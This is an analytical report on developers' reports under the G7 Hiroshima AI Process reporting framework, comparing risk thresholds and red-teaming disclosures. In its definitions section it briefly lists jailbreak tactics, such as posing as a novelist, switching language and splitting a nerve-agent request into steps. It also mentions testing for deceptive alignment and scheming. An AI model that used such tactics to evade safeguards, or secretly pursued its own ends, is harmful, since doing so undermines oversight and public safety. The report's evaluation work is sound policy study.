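# What developer reports under the Hiroshima AI Process framework reveal about risk practices

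## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting framework

The G7 governments and the European Union began the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence, at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. It led to a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a questionnaire on the code, which it calls the reporting framework, and published organisations' answers online. Each organisation's published set of answers is a report. The organisations that have filed reports include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea.

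### The code

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe the process as a response to the rapid spread of generative AI models. Five months after the summit, on 30 October 2023, G7 leaders issued the code, according to the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group). The text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, runs to eight pages. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it as well as companies. The G7 asks them for 11 actions, here in shortened form:

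1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's whole life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities after release and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, and with governments, civil society and academia.
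5. Develop, apply and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
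10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage input data properly and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 of the G7 code lists the dangers developers should look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; physical harm, including through control of critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and breaches of law; threats to democracy and human rights; and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or community.

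The code is vague where it would otherwise constrain developers. They commit to attend to these risks "as appropriate", and their testing should help ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", which the G7 does not define. The closest thing to a prohibition is a sentence in the preamble against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but there is no test for "substantial" either. Developers should document incidents reported to them and share relevant information, but the code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

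### Terms

Neither the code nor the first questionnaire included a glossary. The OECD's summary of the first reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, recommended adding one so that participants would interpret the questions the same way.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A tester might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and, if it refuses, try again by posing as a novelist, switching to another language, or splitting the request into many small steps that each look harmless.

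An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. For example, a hospital's chatbot might tell a patient to take ten times the right dose, and the patient takes it or a nurse notices in time. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, such as a prompt that would make the same chatbot reveal other patients' records. A vulnerability can exist without an incident, but if someone uses that prompt and the records leak, the leak is an incident.

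A risk threshold is a stated level of risk or capability at which an organisation must add safeguards, stop, or escalate the decision. A capability threshold is a risk threshold based on what a model can do. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that can materially help a novice build a biological weapon without specified protections. Frontier safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are published company policies that set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one.

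A system card, or model card, is a narrower document that a developer publishes with a particular model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4, for example, described what outside testers had got early versions of the model to do. Some researchers use "model card" for a document about the model alone and "system card" for one about the whole product around it, but companies use the names loosely.

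A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer puts it to use or offers it to others. For example, a bank that runs its helpline on another company's model is a deployer.

### From the Trento mandate to the launch

The G7 promised in the code to propose monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to the declaration G7 ministers made at Trento, Italy, in March 2024, commits them to introducing ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. The monitoring is meant to foster accountability and to help understand the code's "impact and effectiveness". The second purpose is much harder to achieve. A public statement of practice gives outsiders something to hold an organisation to, but to learn what effect the code has had, they would also need to know what the organisation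 did before the code or would have done without it.

The OECD drafted a questionnaire for the G7 with advice from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 members of the task force that informed the work, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They ranged from developers of advanced systems to firms that audit AI.

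The draft, OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), went through the code action by action, and some of its questions had boxes to tick. A question on testing measures had boxes for red-teaming, independent external tests and quantitative evaluation, and the next item was a request to describe how the organisation conducts red-teaming. After the pilot, the G7 wanted a more streamlined text and less duplication of other reporting schemes. The final version dropped the boxes, and red-teaming appeared in the main question on testing only as an example in brackets, so an organisation could answer that question in full without mentioning it.

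The OECD opened the final questionnaire on 7 February 2025. At the launch, the OECD (2025) said companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" on their risk management. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, lists 13 companies that pledged to take part and a first deadline of 15 April. All 13 eventually reported, though Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October.

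### Version 1 of the questionnaire

Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 lettered questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the code it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
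| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Only the question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks takes a yes or no answer. The rest take free-text answers, and many combine several questions. Question 1e, for example, covers the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risk and their caveats, whether a diverse set of people can use its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether it has incentives for people who disclose them responsibly. An organisation can complete the field by answering the first part at length and skipping the other two.

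The questionnaire covers the three practices unevenly. Incidents come up in eight questions across three sections. Red-teaming appears twice, once as a bracketed example and once in a list of what an organisation might publish. The word "threshold" does not appear. The closest question is the first, on how an organisation defines and classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". Companies that described their thresholds therefore did so largely on their own initiative.

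The OECD estimated in its instructions that the questionnaire would take three to four hours, and it told organisations to leave out confidential or proprietary data. It set no length limit, and Bogen and colleagues found that reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

Any organisation that developed or deployed advanced AI could report if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an international forum on AI policy), or adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. According to Bogen and colleagues, this excluded organisations from 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments had joined the Friends Group of states that support the Hiroshima process.

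The OECD's rules for version 1 required an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers were true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff checked that the organisation came from an eligible country, that it had answered all the questions, and that its links worked, but they did not assess the substance of the report. The OECD then published the report in full and listed the organisation, with its logo, under the HAIP Brand (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). Under the OECD's terms, a listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

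The OECD could still ask privately for supporting information, and it could delist an organisation that missed its yearly report, gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with what it had reported. The last ground fits poorly with the decision not to verify the substance of reports, because the OECD would most likely have to learn of any inconsistency from somebody else.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. This version takes account of each organisation's role, so deployers do not have to work through questions meant for model developers.

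### The first-cycle reporters

Bogen and colleagues counted 24 reporting organisations by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The other three G7 countries, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, had none. Eighteen of the organisations had 250 or more employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.

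The organisations differ more in their place in the supply chain than in their size. Some, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train their own large models. Others are cloud and business software firms (Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce), telecommunications operators (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, TELUS), IT services firms, specialised start-ups, and a German consultancy, Data Privacy and AI, which used its report to outline how it advises clients. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Eight of the 24 wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers; the other ten mixed the two roles or took some other approach. Only a handful of reports from the first cycle therefore describe how the makers of the most capable models handle risk.

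Published sources give the number of first-cycle reports as 19, 20, 24 or 25, and nearly all of the variation comes from timing. The OECD's dated list shows 19 reports by 23 April 2025. TELUS Digital's report on 28 May was the 20th. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA followed between 15 October and 18 November, bringing the total to 24, and Infosys made it 25 on 29 December. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports, correctly gives 19 for that spring, but it prints Rakuten's name twice, so counting the names gives 20. The OECD's main analysis of the first cycle, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 reports, and Bogen and colleagues cover 24.

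The OECD's current web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, says its 2025 analysis covers 25 reports, which contradicts the analysis's own abstract. CAIDP counts 17 organisations in the first wave because its list omits two of the smaller reporters, the Romanian firm MGOIT and West Lake, a research and education service in the United States. The 20 organisations in the 2024 pilot are a separate group. The OECD and *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, date the release of the first reports to April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May.

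Some leading developers have never reported. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, were still missing from the OECD's list at the end of November 2026. Meta and Mistral AI almost certainly knew about the scheme, since both sat on the task force that helped shape it, and Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0. The Canadian developer Cohere did not report in the first cycle and first reported in October 2026. No Chinese developer appears on the list. China is not an OECD member, and the eligibility rule for version 1 seems to have excluded its companies.

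### Decision-useful information

The OECD and the G7 wanted the reports to inform people outside the organisations that write them. Financial reports have long had the same purpose, and the Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting names six qualities that make information useful to people making decisions. The framework is published by the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the financial reporting rules that most countries use. The same qualities apply quite well to AI developers' reports, for example when a hospital has to choose between two suppliers of a medical chatbot and has a report from each.

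Two of the qualities, relevance and faithful representation, are fundamental. Information is relevant if it could affect the decision. An account of how a supplier red-teams its chatbot for dangerous medical advice would be relevant, but a paragraph on its support for digital literacy probably would not. Information is a faithful representation if it is complete, neutral and free from error. A supplier that described only the tests its chatbot passed would not meet this standard, even if every sentence were true.

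The other four make relevant and faithful information more useful. Comparability lets the hospital see real similarities and differences between the two reports, which it cannot do if one supplier counts near misses as incidents and the other counts only injuries. Verifiability means that independent, knowledgeable people could look at the evidence and broadly agree that the account is faithful. Timeliness means that the information arrives while it can still affect the choice. This is hard to achieve with AI, because a report that is accurate in April may describe a model that the supplier has withdrawn by October. Understandability means that a reader who knows the field reasonably well and makes some effort can follow the information.

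The Board ranks the qualities in this order because two prompt, clearly written and easily compared reports are of no use to the hospital if they cover the wrong product or describe the right one inaccurately.

The analogy is imperfect because the Board wrote its framework for investors and lenders and can judge relevance by the decisions they need to make, while the G7 and the OECD never settled on a specific audience. Bogen and colleagues list uncertainty about the audience among the scheme's main problems. Relevance therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of reader, since a report that is useful to a hospital may be of little use to a regulator.

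## What the reports say about risk thresholds

Under version 1, the natural place for an organisation to describe its risk thresholds was question 1a, where the OECD asked how it defines "and/or" classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". An organisation could answer in full without giving a threshold. For example, it could list privacy, bias and security as risks without saying how bad any of them must become before it acts. The "and/or" allowed it to name classes of risk without defining them. The OECD mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example and did not define them, so an organisation could skip the term or interpret it as it liked.

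A working threshold has four parts. If the threshold concerns help with biological weapons, a company has to decide how much help counts as material (the trigger), how it will measure that help (the test), which protections it will add (the safeguard) and who can hold back a release (the decision-maker). An outsider who doesn't know all four will struggle to tell whether the company has kept to its threshold. Version 1 spread these parts across three sections.

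### Four companies with frontier safety frameworks

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all had frontier safety frameworks when they filed their first reports, between 15 and 18 April 2025. The table compares what each company said about the four parts in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (OpenAI, 2025; Google, 2025; Microsoft, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). It covers their answers on identifying risks, plus Google's on safeguards. Anthropic's row applies to its whole report.

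| Company | Trigger | Test | Safeguard | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two named levels, without definitions | Capability evaluations and red-teaming, without a pass mark | Unspecified, but due before release or before further development | Not named |
| Google | Two groups of levels, without definitions | Early-warning evaluations, without a stated alert value | Kinds of safeguard for each group | Not named |
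| Microsoft | Three capabilities, each with a one-sentence definition | Evaluations that involve outside experts | Review and mitigation, or a pause | Not named for models |
| Anthropic | Link only | Link only | Link only | Link only |

Of the four developers, OpenAI explains most clearly what a given risk level prevents it from doing. It says it will not release a model that scores "High" on a dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and will not develop a "Critical" model further until they do. However, its answers on risk identification leave out what a model must be able to do to score High and what would count as sufficiently minimizing the risk.

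In the same answer, OpenAI describes a second scale, from its company-wide risk management. OpenAI sorts risks by type (compliance, security, reputational or operational), rates their likelihood and their impact on users, the public and itself, and compares the result with "defined risk thresholds". It then classes each risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable, in which case it must redesign, escalate or avoid. This is the closest OpenAI comes to answering the part of the question about unreasonable risks, but it does not say how the thresholds are defined. Because the same scale covers damage to reputation and danger to the public, an unacceptable risk might be mainly a risk to OpenAI itself.

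OpenAI does not explain how the two scales relate. Presumably a model can score High and still pose an acceptable risk once the safeguards are in place.

Google answers question 1a mostly with a taxonomy of risks that covers safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It then discusses the capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, called Critical Capability Levels. One group of levels concerns misuse by people, and the other concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate with its developers while pursuing other ends. Google does not describe any individual level in the answer or say how many there are.

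Google tests its models at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between two rounds of tests. It therefore sets an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach the level before the next round. As an invented example, suppose a model reaches a critical level when it can complete 80 of 100 test tasks, and scores could rise by 20 between rounds. Google would then need to set the alert at 60 or lower. During these tests, Google also tries to give the model "scaffolding", extra software and tools like those later users might add, so that the score reflects what people could get the model to do in practice. Google may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up and the margin looks too thin.

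This is a sensible design, and none of the other three companies describes anything like it in answering question 1a or 1b. But Google does not publish an alert value in these answers, and many of the measures it describes are optional. It says it "may" test more often, bring in outside evaluators and, for deceptive alignment, apply automated monitoring. For misuse, it lists security measures against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures at release such as safety training and filtering. A model that reaches a critical level triggers what Google calls an appropriate response plan, but Google does not say here that reaching that level would stop a release.

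Microsoft comes closest to stating triggers. Its report defines the three capabilities that its Frontier Governance Framework tracks. The first is giving "significant capability uplift" to a person trying to develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, meaning that the model makes that person considerably better able to do harm. The second is giving such uplift to a person planning highly disruptive cyberattacks. The third is advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.

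Microsoft then rates a model's risk on each capability as low, medium, high or critical. According to the report, Microsoft may deploy a low-risk or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, while a high-risk or critical-risk model needs further review and mitigation first. The report describes no difference between how Microsoft treats high-risk and critical-risk models.

Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. This goes further than OpenAI's rule in one respect, because OpenAI's stop on development is tied to the Critical level, whereas Microsoft's pause could apply at any level. But the pause is also easier to avoid, because it takes effect only if Microsoft concludes that its own mitigations are inadequate, and Microsoft does not identify in its answer who would decide that.

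Microsoft classifies uses of its systems as well as capabilities. Its Office of Responsible AI sets and updates specific limits on restricted uses. Teams must notify the same office about sensitive uses, which could seriously affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Unsupported uses are ones that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. Microsoft names an office responsible for sensitive uses, but not for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

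Anthropic's report contains no thresholds. Its answer to question 1a is a single sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website, and more than 30 of its 39 answers only give similar directions. Anthropic mentions its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, only under governance, where it links to the policy and says that it teaches the policy to all new staff.

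A company that maintains a detailed public page has good reason to link to it rather than retype it for every questionnaire, and the page may give better information than a paraphrase would. But Anthropic updates the hub as it releases models. The OECD's copy of the report is dated 15 April 2025, while a reader who follows the link in December 2026 sees the hub as it is then.

None of the four companies says in its answer to question 1a whether its current models have reached a threshold, are close to one or are nowhere near. A hospital or a regulator would probably want to know this first.

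### The biological weapons threshold

Biological weapons show how much the reports leave out, since the G7 code names them among the dangers developers should look for. Microsoft includes them in its definition of the first tracked capability. OpenAI mentions biological attacks as an example of a public safety risk and says it tests for biological capabilities. In section 1, Google lists self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion as examples of what it tests for, but not biological weapons. Anthropic's report does not mention biological weapons.

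Even Microsoft's definition leaves much unspecified. "Significant" uplift to "an actor" could mean teaching a student to culture a common pathogen or helping a state laboratory improve a weapon it already has. The two would require models with very different capabilities, and a company watching for one could miss the other.

OpenAI's report cites its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each new model with the tools already on the market, including its own last model, small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them looking significant.

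A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, once connected to suitable equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention.

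Each threshold has its own safeguards. For a High model, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before external release and security controls that also apply during development. The report's description of High omits the security controls, which makes the threshold seem to matter only at launch.

The difference is larger at the Critical level. In the report, a Critical model "require[s] safeguards" before OpenAI develops it further, and a reader would reasonably assume that OpenAI knows what those safeguards are. In the framework, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet done in April 2025. The report's description omits this, which is probably the most important fact about the threshold for anyone judging how well prepared the company was.

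The framework also specifies who decides on safeguards. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for launching products, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI combines evaluations that it can repeat quickly for frequent releases with occasional deeper studies. According to a footnote, it will prioritize biological evaluations and use them as the indicator for chemical weapons too, because biological threats are potentially more severe. This is a defensible use of limited resources, but it means that OpenAI might not directly measure the chemical weapons risk of a model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology.

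In the framework, OpenAI also gives the kind of status report that all four companies left out of their answers to question 1a. It says that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is so high that a model could contribute to a poisoning that killed 50 people without reaching it, though OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

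The framework still requires judgement. OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful" help or "sufficiently" minimised risk, and a well-founded number would be hard to find for biology. Numbers are sometimes possible, as OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that improve themselves shows. One sign of the Critical level is that a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Outsiders could at least debate whether improvement had reached that pace.

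The frameworks also draw different boundaries. Microsoft's first capability covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons but places nuclear and radiological ones in a lower tier for dangers that need more research before it sets thresholds. A reader who sees weapons of mass destruction mentioned in both reports could easily assume that the companies have made the same commitment.

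### Organisations without frontier models

A capability threshold would have been of little use to most first-cycle reporters. Salesforce's report of the same title (2025) begins its answer to question 1a by describing a method for assessing risk rather than listing classes of risk. Salesforce argues that business software customers adapt AI systems to many different settings, so developers do best to assess the adverse impacts they can reasonably foresee from a system's use.

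The argument is sound but incomplete. The same Salesforce tool might sort complaints for one customer and help another decide whom to refund, and the risk lies mainly in the second use. But a commitment to assess impacts doesn't set a level of risk at which Salesforce must act. Salesforce could assess a product thoroughly, find a serious problem and release it anyway without contradicting this part of its answer.

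TELUS Digital does not deploy advanced AI systems, so it has no advanced model to apply a threshold to.

Other organisations classified risks using existing frameworks, such as the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's AI Act, according to the OECD. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations preparing to report, lists the Act's four levels in its glossary as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The level depends largely on what a system is for. A spam filter falls near the bottom and a program that screens job applicants falls near the top, even if both run on the same model.

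Classes based on use are easier for outsiders to apply than capability thresholds. Anyone who learns that an employer uses AI to screen applicants can see that the use is sensitive, whereas finding out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes specialist tests and access to the model. But they are poorly suited to dangers that come from the model itself. If a general-purpose chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent, it can do so whether a company has deployed it for customer service or for homework help. Microsoft classifies both capabilities and uses, which seems right for a company that builds models and also sells products based on them.

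The OECD's 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports, by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito, found that organisations developing highly capable models "have implemented capability thresholds to trigger additional safeguards". It also found that larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them.

The finding on thresholds correctly describes the policies of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's too if one follows the links. But "implemented" is too strong. The answers to question 1a show that companies have written thresholds down. They give no example of a model reaching one, or of a company adding a safeguard or delaying a launch as a result. The OECD did not verify the companies' answers. The summary also doesn't mention how much the thresholds differ, or how few of them a reader could apply using the reports alone.

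### Changes since April 2025

Companies revise their frameworks more often than they file reports. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the same day as its report, which was already partly out of date. In the report, OpenAI says that it tests for "model autonomy" risks, as described in the framework, but it had removed that category in version 2. It made self-improvement a tracked risk with its own thresholds, and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the lower research tier.

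The same revision reduced OpenAI's capability levels to two and removed persuasion from the framework, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Microsoft, by contrast, has since expanded its list. The February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* has capability thresholds in five areas, including two that are absent from the 2025 report, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's next report did not appear until 2 October 2026, so for more than seven months the OECD's site listed three tracked capabilities when the company had five.

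OpenAI's thresholds have also become harder to follow from a single document. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, but it now has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it ties to legal requirements and which may define catastrophic risk differently.

The OECD has changed its question too. The first question in its 2026 questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, includes a box for organisations that set capability thresholds and require safeguards once a model reaches them. The box alone would reveal very little, because OpenAI and Microsoft could both tick it despite the differences between their policies. Organisations must also answer a new question, 1A, about how they define the thresholds at which severe risks may become "unreasonable" without adequate mitigation. They can base these thresholds on capability or on the severity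 of harm, and may add how their safeguards increase from one level to the next.

The OECD points respondents to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a model for thresholds based on capability. Microsoft traces its framework to the same commitments, which it and fifteen other AI companies made voluntarily. This may help explain why several companies described thresholds in 2025 without prompting from the OECD, since they had already written them for another purpose.

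Another compulsory question, 2A, covers much of what was missing from the first-cycle answers. Organisations must state who has authority to deploy a model or system, what evidence they need, who must sign off and which safeguards must be in place. Under question 1A, organisations without formal thresholds may still describe their policies or decision procedures instead. That is reasonable for a small deployer, but the OECD leaves the option open to frontier developers too.

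The OECD lists second-cycle reports dated 2 October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce, Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, KDDI and TELUS. The new questions required these organisations to address thresholds and deployment decisions directly, but neither question asks whether any of their current models has reached a threshold.

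## What the reports say about red-teaming

A capability threshold works only if a company can test whether a model has reached it. Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire had three main questions on testing: how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development (1c), whether it uses independent outside expertise (1f), and how it acts on the results (2b).

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that experts have red-teamed its medical chatbot. The experts might be two of the supplier's own engineers who spent an afternoon on it, or ten pharmacists who spent three months. They might have tested last year's version, or looked for insulting replies when the hospital is worried about wrong doses. Before relying on the statement, the hospital would want to know who the testers were, how independent they were, which version they tested and for how long, which harms they looked for, what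 they found, and what the supplier then changed.

The table shows what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft reported on these questions in April 2025. It leaves out Anthropic because the company answered all three questions about testing by referring readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Transparency Hub.

| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | More than 100 outsiders for GPT-4o; METR, Apollo and two government institutes | Two in-house teams; unnamed outside groups | A central team for high-risk products, product teams for the rest; unnamed outside experts |
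| Independence | Outsiders, on unstated terms | Outside groups design their own tests | Central team separate from product teams |
| Version | Several snapshots of GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5, no snapshot identified | No model named |
| Time | "Several months" | Full-time for some groups, one or two days a week for others; no total | Not stated |
| Harms | Scheming and autonomy for o1; otherwise a wide range of fields | Self-proliferation, hacking, child safety, persuasion | Sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content; election information; protected material |
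| Findings | None | None | None for a named product |
| Changes | Kinds of fix, without a case | None | Improvements to the tests themselves |

The companies tell readers far more about how they organise testing than about what came of it.

### In-house teams

Microsoft explains most clearly who tests what. It set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for security flaws and later expanded the team's work to other risks. The team works separately from the product teams and manually tests the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk. Product teams generally test their other products themselves, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch.

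Specialists are scarce, so it makes sense to reserve them for the riskiest products. That makes the risk designation important, but Microsoft does not explain in its answer on testing who makes it or on what criteria. The team's independence protects against engineers evaluating their own work, but the testers still work for a company that would rather launch its product than delay it.

Google has two in-house red teams. Its AI Red Team imitates real attackers, using intelligence from other parts of the company about current threats. Its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before products launch and, judging by its name, concentrates on harmful content.

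Google also separates red-teaming from evaluation. It says evaluation focuses mainly on known risks, while red-teaming looks for unknown ones too. Microsoft similarly distinguishes finding risks from measuring them. A red team might discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, and an evaluation could then show how often it does so. A company that reports only the problems it found, or only how often they occur, leaves out information a buyer needs.

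Some of the red-teaming in the reports tests a developer's security rather than the behaviour of its models. OpenAI works with a security firm, SpecterOps, to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. These simulations could show whether an intruder might steal a model, but they do not test if the model would help someone build a weapon.

The Japanese technology company NEC answers the question about red-teaming almost entirely in terms of software security. Depending on the security level, it requires or recommends that developers check their own systems with vulnerability scans and penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a computer system. Before shipping, it uses CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. These checks would not reveal whether a chatbot gives patients dangerous advice.

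NEC also has a heading for "independent external testing", but says there that the testers may be an in-house team or security specialists from another NEC group company, provided that they are separate from the project. Most readers would call that internal testing. In answer to 1f, NEC adds that outsiders assess the security of its generative AI, so it seems to do some external testing in the usual sense too. The heading alone doesn't show which kind any given product received.

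### Outside testers

OpenAI gives the most specific example of outside testing. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They had access to successive snapshots of the model over several months, as its training and safeguards developed.

The range of languages matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Thai. Access to early snapshots gives a company time to fix what testers find, but by launch some flaws may have disappeared and new ones appeared. OpenAI does not give the total time spent testing, so a hundred people could each have worked for three hours or three months.

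OpenAI also names organisations that have tested its models: the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, and two independent groups, METR and Apollo. METR set the o1 model tasks in autonomy and AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own ends. None of the other three companies names an outside evaluator of a particular model in its answers to 1c and 1f. Names are useful because a sceptical reader can ask the testers or look for their own publications.

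OpenAI does not say in these answers whether it paid the groups, what access they had beyond an ordinary user's, or whether they could publish without its approval. It includes their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", a wording that lets it choose which ones to include.

Google says more about how its outside testers worked and less about who they were. For Gemini 1.5, they included subject experts and a government body, but Google names none of them. The testers designed their own methods. Some groups worked full-time and others one or two days a week. Some explored the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported figures. Google's internal team and governance groups received the results.

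This describes a serious programme well, but "full-time" is hard to interpret without the number of weeks. The example was also becoming dated, since Google discusses the staged release of Gemini 2.0 elsewhere in the same report.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, describes more of Google's terms for outside testers, drawing on a Google technical report and a company survey. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, pays the testers for their time and does not log their queries or the model's replies, although testers share some of these by agreement. After the testers hand over their analyses and data, Google's experts rate the severity of the harms and write the reports.

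The payment is not very troubling, since companies pay their financial auditors too. It matters more that Google's own reviewers rate the severity of what the outside testers find. If an outside chemist considered an answer dangerous and Google's reviewers considered it minor, the minor rating would presumably go into the report. Google's answer to the OECD covers the testers' freedom to design tests but not how the results are rated.

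At Microsoft, many of the outside experts instead write test prompts, help define particular harms, and advise on translating tests into other languages. This can make a test much better, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in whether a product has passed. For highly capable models, Microsoft does involve qualified outsiders, "as appropriate", in evaluating the capabilities it tracks.

NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, seeks third-party red-teaming for language models that the general public will use. For systems that answer questions using one organisation's own documents, its internal teams check that the system functions and operates properly. A public model faces more potential attackers, but an internal system may hold payroll files or patient records, and checking that it works doesn't test whether an employee can trick it into revealing them. In its answer on outside expertise,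 NTT describes taking ideas from international discussions, industry groups and academics when it revises its risk definitions, which is separate from testing its systems.

### Microsoft's measurement pipeline

People can try only so many prompts, so several reporting organizations also use software to attack their own systems. Google trains AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in other AI systems. Microsoft released a tool called PyRIT in February 2024 that generates new test prompts from ones people have written and scores the replies automatically. Microsoft reports that the tool has over 2,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that developers have copied it more than 200 times. These measures of popularity are among the most precise figures in its answer.

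Microsoft's account of its separate measurement pipeline is the most detailed description of a testing method in the four reports. The pipeline has three components: the system under test, an AI model that plays a hostile user, and another AI model that acts as judge.

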